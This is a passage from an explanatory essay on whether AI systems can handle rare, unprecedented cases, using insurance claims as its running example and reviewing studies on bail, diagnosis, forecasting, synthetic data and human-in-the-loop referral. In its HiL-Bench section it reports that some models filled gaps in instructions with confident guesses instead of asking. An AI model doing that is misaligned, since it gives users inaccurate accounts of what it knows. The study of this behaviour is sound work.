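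Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) found a similar result for mental health practitioners. They identified 67 studies from 56 years of research, and in the most rigorous group of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners.

Experts sometimes object that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl replied with the example of someone who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver holding one bullet or one holding five. Nobody would ignore the proportions just because the game is a unique event. Allport's objection is stronger when there is a specific reason to think the proportions don't apply, as with the broken leg.

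The meta-analyses provide little evidence about such cases. A study can compare an expert with a formula only if somebody has recorded the outcomes of many similar decisions, which is when a formula should do well. In an earlier paper, Grove and Meehl discussed the eight studies out of 136 that clearly favoured the clinicians. They attributed those results partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having received information that the formula lacked.

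### Judges and bail

Bail hearings offer a large modern test. An American judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York cases and compared its choices with the judges'.

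The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and his co-authors got around this by relying on courts' more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and the records show how all 90 behaved. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released.

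In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, but violent crime fell too. Holding the jailing rate fixed matters because a judge may release more people out of greater concern for liberty, not because of poor predictions.

Judges see the defendant in person, so they might notice rare but decisive facts that the file leaves out. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the file. Its decisions were better than the judges'. If the judges had been making good use of what they saw in court, the model should have done worse, because it lacked that information.

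A simple rule predicted which defendants would fail to appear in court better than judges did, and as well as complex models with 64 features. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) describes the rule, which other researchers tested on 165,000 criminal cases. A defendant gets 3 points for being 18 to 20 years old, 2 for being 21 to 30, or 1 for being 31 to 50. One earlier failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The rule recommends release if the total is below 3.5. A 25-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 2 and would be released, while one who has missed a single date scores 4 and would have to post bail.

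But these results are averages too, so they would hardly change if judges did much better with the rare defendant whose situation no court had seen before. The bail study is strong evidence against leaving routine predictions to judges, but we can't use it to determine who should decide unprecedented cases.

### Theories that go against the data

Some management scholars argue that people have an ability that averages like these do not measure. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, say that people can form a belief that the existing evidence contradicts, work out what would have to be true for it to hold, and run experiments to produce the missing evidence. They call this mismatch between belief and evidence a *data-belief asymmetry*. In their view, an AI system learns from past data and so tends to reach whatever conclusions those data support.

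The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine carrying a person could never fly. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also dismissed the idea. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Someone who took this evidence at face value would have expected the Wrights to fail.

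The Wrights interpreted the same evidence differently. They asked why each earlier attempt had failed, and divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh. They used their theory to decide which data to collect. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

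People sometimes deal with an unprecedented case by forming a theory and using it to decide what to investigate. For example, a claims handler who suspects that a captain is lying about a damaged hull knows to call the harbour master.

The example is weaker as a comparison between people and machines. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose it "opportunistically" and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. Kelvin, LeConte and Newcomb were human experts too. If hundreds of inventors believed in impossible machines and two believed in a possible one, ignoring the evidence would mostly lead to failure.

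The Wrights could have accepted the evidence for LeConte's pessimism and still had good reason to pay for the wind tunnel. Suppose they had put the chance of success at only 2%, the cost at $1,000 and the value of a working aeroplane at $1 million. The expected gain would have been $20,000, twenty times the cost.

Felin and Holweg also claim that a language model does not reason and cannot go beyond its training data. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, a blog post, disputes the related claim that AI inherently cannot form causal theories. Later results have made both claims hard to defend in their strong form. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying moves, usually in fewer moves than people needed, and OpenAI's models had solved some open problems in mathematics. Games give feedback within seconds, though, while the Wrights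 spent four years on their problem. These results don't show whether an AI system can choose a promising unpopular theory and pursue it for years, which few people can do.

### Stable and unstable worlds

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the more modest claim that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with a lot of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the *stable-world principle*. By uncertainty he means that nobody can list everything that might happen, and so can't assign the possibilities meaningful probabilities. Chess, unlike an insurance market, is stable because its rules never change.

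Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent choosing whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday, a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. The river would still look safer with one more accident on its record, but the parent has good reason to think the river has changed.

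His evidence comes from Google Flu Trends, which learned from past winters and then underestimated flu-related visits to doctors for months when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. Google's engineers increased the number of variables from 45 to about 160, but the new version overestimated visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Between 2007 and 2015, a rule that repeated the latest week's figure had an average error of 9%, compared with 20% for Google's system.

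This supports Gigerenzer's warning about complex algorithms trained on old data, but the best forecasts came from a one-line algorithm, not a doctor. In another study he cites, no model beat the simple rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks. A modern system also does not have to rely on old data alone, because someone can put this week's figures, or the news about the crocodile, into its prompt.

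The principle also predicts that experts should have an advantage in forecasting human behaviour, which is uncertain in Gigerenzer's sense. Yet in his own bail example, a rule with two features outperformed judges. He also notes that COMPAS, commercial software that uses more than 130 variables to estimate a defendant's risk, was no more accurate than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, so neither complexity nor expertise seemed necessary for that level of accuracy.

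### Difficult diagnoses

Studies of language models use cases closer to the unusual ones in the argument. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested doctors and AI systems on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The doctors and AI systems started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests. A separate language model had the full case file and revealed only the information they requested.

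Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play several doctors who debate what to ask next. Microsoft compared it with OpenAI's o3 model working alone and with 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, standard | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

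The doctors were generalists, who in practice would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft also barred them from using search engines, reference works and AI tools, partly because a search could have turned up the published case. These were severe handicaps, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how AI compares with a hospital. The test also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show whether the system would wrongly diagnose them with rare diseases.

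Later comparisons removed some of these handicaps. Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced hospital doctors the same records for just under 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available on arrival, o1 gave a correct or very close diagnosis for about two-thirds of the patients, while each doctor did so for roughly half. But these were ordinary emergency patients, so the study is weaker evidence about rare cases. Both o1 and o3 are also well behind the leading models of 2026.

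Rare diseases are not quite unprecedented either. Nearly every case in the journal ends with a named diagnosis that others have written about, so a model could have read about the disease even if no doctor in the study had ever treated it. In medicine, broad reading may matter more than personal experience for the cases that look strangest to a generalist. Microsoft's test did not include illnesses that nobody had yet described.

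### Questions about the future

Forecasting removes the possibility that the answer is in the training data, because the event has not happened yet. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who says 90% about an event that happens scores 0.01 on that question.

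The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty (lower scores are better). The institute projected that the models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued.

Small teams of professional forecasters also scored higher than teams of the best AI bots in quarterly tournaments that Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran from mid-2024 to mid-2025. But in Metaculus's open competition in the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants, ahead of nearly all the people who took part. All these results predate the strongest models of 2026.

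An older study, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, found that people and statistical models were about equally accurate in its setting, and warned that algorithms don't necessarily beat people under deep uncertainty. The human lead since then has come from unusually skilled forecasters, so an employer deciding whether to keep its claims handlers needs a study that compares AI with claims handlers.

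A question can have an unknown answer without being a new kind of question. For example, forecasters predicting whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month can look at hundreds of earlier decisions. A fair test of whether human experts judge unprecedented cases better would separately score the questions that have no useful record of similar cases.

### What happened in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was a sudden break with the past. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, to make four predictions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. For each, they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. Good ranges would have contained about three of the four outcomes, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average. The experts underestimated how bad the pandemic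 would be. A group of more than 2,000 members of the public did worse, so expertise helped, but the study did not compare either group with a machine.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues compared people with models, using weekly Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland between October 2020 and March 2021. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast was better than the combined models at predicting cases but worse at predicting deaths. One likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can learn, while cases depend on new restrictions and how people respond to them. That pattern fits Gigerenzer's principle. By October, though, both the people and the models had more than six months of data on the disease, and the models were mostly epidemiological and statistical, without a language model's general knowledge.

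None of these studies gives experienced workers and a current AI system the same unprecedented cases, with the tools each would normally use. An insurer could run such a study. If it receives 50 claims a day and 3% are of a new kind, it will collect about 375 of the new kind in a year. It could send each one to a handler and to a model, then have senior staff grade the decisions without knowing which were the model's. That many claims would probably be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

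The grading would be harder than the counting, because experts often disagree. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its claims adjusters to value the same realistic cases independently. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43% of their average, for example £7,850 against £12,150. Handlers would presumably disagree at least as much about a plumbed-in aquarium, so the insurer would need several graders for each claim. A few disputes would reach a court or an ombudsman, and the insurer could check the handler's answer and the model's against the ruling.

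## Can the missing examples be supplied, or the need for them reduced?

An insurer that is short of examples can collect more, have a machine write some, or look for a system that needs fewer. Which of these helps depends on what is missing. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage in its September 2026 essay. A shortage of *quantity* means there are too few examples of a familiar kind, such as burst-pipe claims. A shortage of *quality* means the examples show the right skill done badly, perhaps because tired handlers rushed their decisions. A shortage of *coverage* means the examples leave out some skill or knowledge.

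The training data lacks examples like the aquarium claim, and adding another 100,000 burst-pipe claims would do little to fix that. Marine files that omit the call to the harbour master also leave a gap, but it is easier to fill because handlers make such calls all the time and somebody only has to record them.

### Recording people at work

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience in four months. At 160 hours a month each, that is 640,000 hours of work. The recordings would show steps that are missing from finished files, such as which document a handler opened first and who she called.

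Recordings from many workers would still miss some rare cases. If 1,000 claims handlers each closed five claims a day, they would record about 415,000 claims in four months. If new kinds of claim follow the square-root pattern used earlier, the chance that the next claim is of a new kind would fall from 3% to about 0.5%. Recordings made from May to August would also include hardly any claims for frozen pipes.

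Some jobs depend on knowledge that only one person has, so AI can't learn them from recordings of 1,000 people. Forethought expects AI to learn these jobs by shadowing that person, as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

A bigger obstacle is that companies may refuse to share their data. An insurer's files may be its main advantage over its competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on the files. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests paying for the data with shares in the AI company, or training a separate model that only the insurer can use.

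A separate model protects the insurer's secrets but learns from less data. Ten insurers with 10,000 claims apiece would each face a 3% chance that their next claim is of a new kind. If they pooled their files and all received the same kinds of claim, the chance would be just under 1%.

Employees may also resist recording the work that will train their replacement, and Forethought accepts that some companies will be slow or hold out for more money. It thinks holding out becomes difficult in a competitive industry once one company has automated. That argument is weaker for government departments, which have no competitors to lose customers to.

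The four-month estimate also assumes a future AI that learns from experience about as efficiently as a person. Forethought doesn't claim that today's methods could learn any job from 300 years of recordings.

### Having a model write the examples

When a company can't collect more text, it can have a model write some. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this without copying from a stronger model. They searched a collection of web pages for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They then used the model to write new related documents for those across the collection. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines.

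They compared three models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score on six sets of questions |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same 10 billion repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The synthetic text therefore recovered 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. The 2026 version by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training runs, raises the figure to as much as 60%. However, the researchers did not have enough text for a full twentyfold comparison in those runs. The model with the most real text had 482 billion different tokens, less than ten times the 50 billion the others had, and was trained on them about twice. A smaller test suggested that repeating the text once does little harm, so the 60% figure is probably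 about right.

Yang and colleagues say that scores like these tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, getting 42% of the benefit of a twentyfold increase is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much data. That would be valuable to an AI company, but it is small compared with the gap Patel sees between models and people, which is a factor of thousands or more.

A model can learn from synthetic text based on documents it already has. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a weakness in transformers, which can train on "A is B" and still fail to infer "B is A". Synthetic text can state such connections outright. For an insurer, it could explain what a hundred court rulings on fixtures imply for hot tubs, boilers and aquariums, but it couldn't supply a ruling that no court has made.

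Generating synthetic documents also introduces factual errors. An automated check found them in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7% of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the real documents.

Synthetic data can also help when it contains no facts. Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules before training it on ordinary text. It then learned from the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that had started from scratch. About 160 million tokens of these patterns worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of web text, probably because predicting the grids required the model to work out an unfamiliar rule from context, which is also useful for reading.

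### When models train on their own output

Repeated training on synthetic data can erase some kinds of cases, starting with the rarest. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves a plumbed-in aquarium. A model learns that frequency exactly and writes 1,000 claims to train its successor. The chance that none of them involves an aquarium is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor has no aquarium claims to learn from and won't write any either. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the chance that aquarium claims have disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

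Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of decline, known as *model collapse*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on text written by its predecessor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller.

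Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers could avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. They proved for a simple statistical model that the error keeps growing if the data is replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if synthetic data is added, however many generations follow. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture containing some human data.

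Collapse is therefore avoidable if a company keeps its real examples. But keeping them only preserves the coverage it already has.

### Practising in an imagined world

A system can also generate its own training examples. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. Once the model predicts well enough, a program can practise on its predictions, trying thousands of actions for every one it takes in reality.

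Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, gave such a program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari video games. The program learned a model of each game and used it to look ahead before choosing a move. To compare different games, the researchers used the score

$$\frac{\text{program's points} - \text{random play's points}}{\text{person's points} - \text{random play's points}}$$

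A score of 1 matches the human player. The program averaged 2.43 and had a median of 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied enormously:

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.18 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,974.0 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
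| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it crosses a busy road, so a program that never gets across has no success to learn from. Private Eye, a detective game, also requires long searches between rewards. Knoche suggests that people do better on games like these because they already have some idea of what is worth trying.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when comparing people with machines. If a program plays 100 real games of chess and 40 million imagined ones, he considers the imagined games an important fact about how it learns. But he agrees that distinguishing real from imagined experience is useful when computing is plentiful and real data are scarce, which is the insurer's situation.

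Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned to simulate the building game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing it, then practised in that simulation without playing the real game. The researchers wanted a method suitable for robots, because a half-trained robot can be dangerous and somebody has to reset the room after every attempt. An insurer has a similar reason not to let a half-trained system practise on real customers.

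They then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI system, trained on about 100 times as many hours of video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 was still far less reliable than they are.

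The recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, but the world model needed few of them. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure. This is encouraging for workplace recording, because plain video is easier to collect than a log of every action.

The world model also learned to predict the effects of actions in two strange regions of Minecraft from footage alone, with no record of the players' actions there. But its predictions for one region were poor when it had no footage of that region. Practice in imagination gets more out of the situations in the recordings, but it can't be relied on for parts of the world that the recordings omit.

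*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares Dreamer 4 to a language model that trains on text it generates. In the language model's case, the same network both simulates what happens and chooses what to do. For example, a language model could play an angry policyholder while a copy of it handled the claim.

Somebody would still have to judge the result. Minecraft recordings include an entry when a player obtains a diamond, and Hafner and colleagues used those entries to teach Dreamer 4 what to aim for. A claims file has no equivalent entry showing that a decision was fair. Dreamer 4's world model can also use only the last 9.6 seconds, while a disputed claim can take a year. Engineers can already simulate rare road events because they can use physics to calculate whether two cars collide. But Knoche says nobody has built a world model that covers as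 broad a range of tasks as language models handle.

### Learning on the job

A trainee handler learns much of her job after she starts it. *Continual learning* means improving from experience in this way without losing earlier skills.

Today's language models do part of this through their prompts and saved notes. A handler can correct a decision, the model can write down the correction, and the software can show it the note when a similar claim arrives. Better memory of this kind greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But more experience does not always help. GPT-5.5 did worse on a hard maze after practising on easier ones.

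Prompt space is also limited. A million tokens would hold less than a third of the 3 million words or more a trainee takes in during her first year. Notes are shorter, but the model must select what to write down before it is clear which details will matter. Forethought considers in-context learning much more data-efficient than training from scratch, but says it still has big weaknesses. Forethought expects models to learn more on the job if they can store internal representations instead of just words.

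The alternative is to change the model's parameters after each batch of cases. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters wrote its own training notes about short passages. After training on a passage alone, it answered 33.5% of questions about that passage from memory. When it also trained on its notes, after reinforcement learning had taught it to write useful ones, it answered 47.0%. But as it learned more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

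Training a model on new examples can erase old skills because it adjusts the same parameters that store them. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training. An insurer could retrain its claims system this way every month, but the system would learn about a new type of heat pump weeks after the first claim instead of the same afternoon.

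Knoche thinks continual learning in fields that are hard to simulate or check will require two advances, a world model to practise in and a good way of moving knowledge from the prompt into the parameters. He expects such a system to need few real cases but a lot of computing for each. It would also have to find out which of its decisions were wrong, although wrongly refused policyholders may never complain.

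### Finding a better way to learn

Forethought places most of its hope in a better learning algorithm. It expects AI to match people at AI research first, then to improve its own software very quickly inside data centres. This would produce an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person, or better. A few months of workplace recordings would then be enough for most jobs.

Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains, even though trained networks transfer badly. This responds to the possible objection that an algorithm developed on programming puzzles might fail in a claims office. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games. Transformers were first developed to process language and now handle images and sound. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people use it to do string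 theory.

These examples show that an algorithm can transfer much further than any one network trained with it. But they are all successes, and a fair test would also count algorithms that worked in one field and failed in the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues provide a small test of this kind. Their algorithm, EfficientZero V2, did better than its main rival on 50 of 66 tasks, which ranged from video games to controlling simulated robots, but it scored nothing on the video game Freeway. All 66 tasks had automatic scores, so the results couldn't show whether the algorithm could learn from a claims handler's explanations.

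Forethought's plan accounts for this problem. Developers would build an algorithm using a few digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft and government computer systems, and keep revising it until it worked on those too.

Forethought also identifies two drawbacks, the first of which it calls the *human-quality ceiling*. Companies can now improve their data by paying bankers or lawyers to demonstrate their work, but once a model surpasses those experts, it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for much longer about each one. Forethought points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. This approach works well for software, but less well for the aquarium, where checking a decision takes nearly as much judgement as making it.

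The other disadvantage, the *paradigm tax*, comes from the shortage of tutorials on techniques that AI has just invented. An AI can generate many varied examples for its successor, but that takes time and computing power.

Forethought argues that these delays would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on, halving each time. The whole series takes 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the series takes 36 months, but progress still accelerates. This depends on the slowdown staying the same at each step. If it doubled each time, from 1.5 times to 3 and then 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown, but nobody has measured it.

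The argument also depends on AI automating AI research first. Forethought admits that data shortages might significantly delay this, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from but much less data that shows good research judgement. Its solution for claims handling therefore requires AI to overcome a similar shortage in AI research, though AI companies can study this one closely.

### Could any amount of data be enough?

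All these remedies rely on the assumption that past experience, real or invented, can prepare an AI system for future work. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reject this assumption in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They argue that human affairs are an open, changing system whose elements keep affecting one another in new ways. Such a system has no fixed distribution, so no record of its past is a representative sample of its future.

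Ten thousand claims from 2015 are a worse guide to next year's claims than ten thousand rolls of a die are to next year's rolls, and another million claims from 2015 would not fix that. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI can be useful where conditions are stable or the task is narrow. But they hold that it is mathematically impossible for any machine to have general intelligence like a person's, which makes theirs an argument for the strong conclusion.

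They are right that no fixed set of data is enough for a job that keeps changing. Suppose new laws and products change the right decision on 2% of claims each year. A system that learned the job perfectly and then stopped learning would be wrong on about 10% of claims after five years, however much old data it had used. But if the insurer updated the system with these changes every month, the error rate would never rise much above 0.17%. A changing job therefore requires frequent updates, but an update may need only a single sentence about a new court ruling.

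People also lack a representative sample of the future, yet an experienced claims handler can make a sensible decision about an aquarium.

Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people do not work by fitting a model to a sample. They describe the human brain as a complex, changing system that evolved to cope with a world that is also complex and changing. They argue that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer, so machines cannot acquire its abilities.

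That answer shifts the argument from a shortage of data to the claim that a machine would have to reproduce the workings of a brain to do what a brain does. But a new claims handler can do the job even though she can't predict her predecessor's thoughts on every claim and nobody could write equations for either of them. A machine would likewise need to make good decisions, but not the same decisions for the same reasons. To establish a permanent limit, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that making good decisions requires something no computer can do.

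Conversation is a useful test because it is open and changing in the way Landgrebe and Smith describe, and they argued in 2022 that machines would not master human language. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that five minutes of chat is not mastery of language. But the model's training data were no more representative of future conversations than old claims are of future claims, and it still coped with conversations nobody had had before.

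## Does a shortage of examples prevent the full automation of a job?

A system that is unreliable on rare cases may still do most of a job. An insurer, for example, can let it decide the claims it handles well and have it refer the rest to a person. How much work is left for people depends on how often unusual claims arrive, how accurate the system is on them, and whether it can identify them.

In an example with invented accuracy figures, 300 of 10,000 claims (3%) are of a new kind. The system decides 99% of the 9,700 routine claims correctly, but only 60% of the new ones. Working alone, it makes 97 errors on routine claims and 120 on new ones, or 217 in all.

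Now suppose the system refers 80% of the new claims and 5% of the routine ones to handlers. Handlers see 240 new claims and 485 routine ones, 725 in total. The system decides the other 60 new claims and 9,215 routine ones, and gets about 24 and 92 of them wrong, or about 116 in total. If handlers are right on 85% of new claims and 99% of routine ones, they add about 41 errors, bringing the total to 157.

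The improvement comes almost entirely from recognising which claims are new:

| What the system refers | Claims people see | Machine errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 217 |
| 725 claims picked at random | 725 | 201 |
| 20% of new claims, 5% of routine ones | 545 | 188 |
| 80% of new claims, 5% of routine ones | 725 | 116 |
| Every new claim and no routine ones | 300 | 97 |

Even if the system recognised every new kind of claim, 97 errors would remain, because it also gets some routine claims wrong. To catch those, it would have to detect its own mistakes on claims that look familiar.

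Referred claims also take longer on average than other claims. If a handler needs 20 minutes for a routine claim and two hours for a new one, the 10,000 claims would have taken about 3,830 hours before automation. The 725 referrals are about 7% of the claims, but they would take about 640 hours, or a sixth of that time. An office with 60 handlers could do the work without 50 of them, but it would still need the other ten, so the job would not be fully automated.

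### Do current systems know when to ask?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents ask for help when they need it. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question was about one of the gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent got it right in at least one of three attempts. These are the results for the database tasks:

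| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model solved even 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models seldom asked and filled the gaps with confident guesses, while Gemini asked many vague questions about the databases. The scoring is harsh because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If it finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts.

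Scores have since risen quickly. In June 2026, the best model on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 27.67% of all tasks. By late October, Muse Wonder 1.0 had reached 79.67% and GPT-6 Astra 65.32%. Training probably explains part of the rise. Trinh and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and what it learned on one type of task carried over to the other. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are also public, so some models may have been trained on them.

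But a gap in the instructions differs from an unfamiliar case. Every gap in the test has one right answer, which the simulated colleague knows. An agent that notices a missing definition of "quick" might still treat the aquarium as an ordinary leak, because the claim form is complete. These scores suggest that companies can train models to ask for missing facts, but they don't measure what share of new claims a system would refer.

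### Passing exceptions to experts

Firms divided work into routine cases and exceptions long before AI. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers face both common and rare problems. Learning to solve more of them is costly, but so is asking someone else, because it takes up that person's time. The cheapest arrangement is a pyramid in which most workers learn to solve only the most common problems and pass the rest up to a smaller group of experts, who may pass the rarest ones up again.

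If workers solve a share $F$ of their problems, and a question takes up $h$ times as much of an expert's time as a case takes of a worker's, one expert can support

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

workers. With $F$ at 90% and $h$ at one half, that is 20 workers. At 95% it is 40. A claims system that gets better at the common cases therefore needs fewer experts behind it for the same number of claims, even if it never learns to handle the exceptions.

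Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) added AI to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They assume that computing power can run many AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, and that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve all the easier ones. If the AI's knowledge is similar to that of the less knowledgeable people, it takes over routine work and people move towards the exceptions. People move towards routine work instead if the AI's knowledge matches that of the experts, because the AI then handles the hard problems.

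In this model, people keep the work of handling exceptions only as long as AI knows less than the experts do. But the model's assumption that a system able to solve hard problems can also solve easier ones fits today's AI badly. A system like GPT-5.6 Sol can solve an open problem in mathematics and still do badly at simple games, so a firm can't simply give it every task below some level of difficulty.

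### Is the last part of a job worth automating?

Even if a company could train a system to handle the exceptions, paying people might be cheaper. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. It treats a task as a set of classification decisions that must be made with a required level of accuracy. A firm chooses how accurate to make its AI, and people do the remaining work. Because the last errors cost the most to remove, firms often stop short of full automation.

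A calculation with invented figures shows the effect. An insurer decides 100,000 claims a year and pays £50 each time a person has to take over a claim the system would get wrong. Training the system to a 10% error rate costs £10,000 a year, and each further tenfold cut in errors multiplies that cost by 100, as on the learning curve for noisy data.

| Error rate | Training | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
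| 10% | £10,000 | £500,000 | £510,000 |
| 3.4% | £87,000 | £170,000 | £257,000 |
| 1% | £1 million | £50,000 | £1.05 million |
| 0.1% | £100 million | £5,000 | £100 million |

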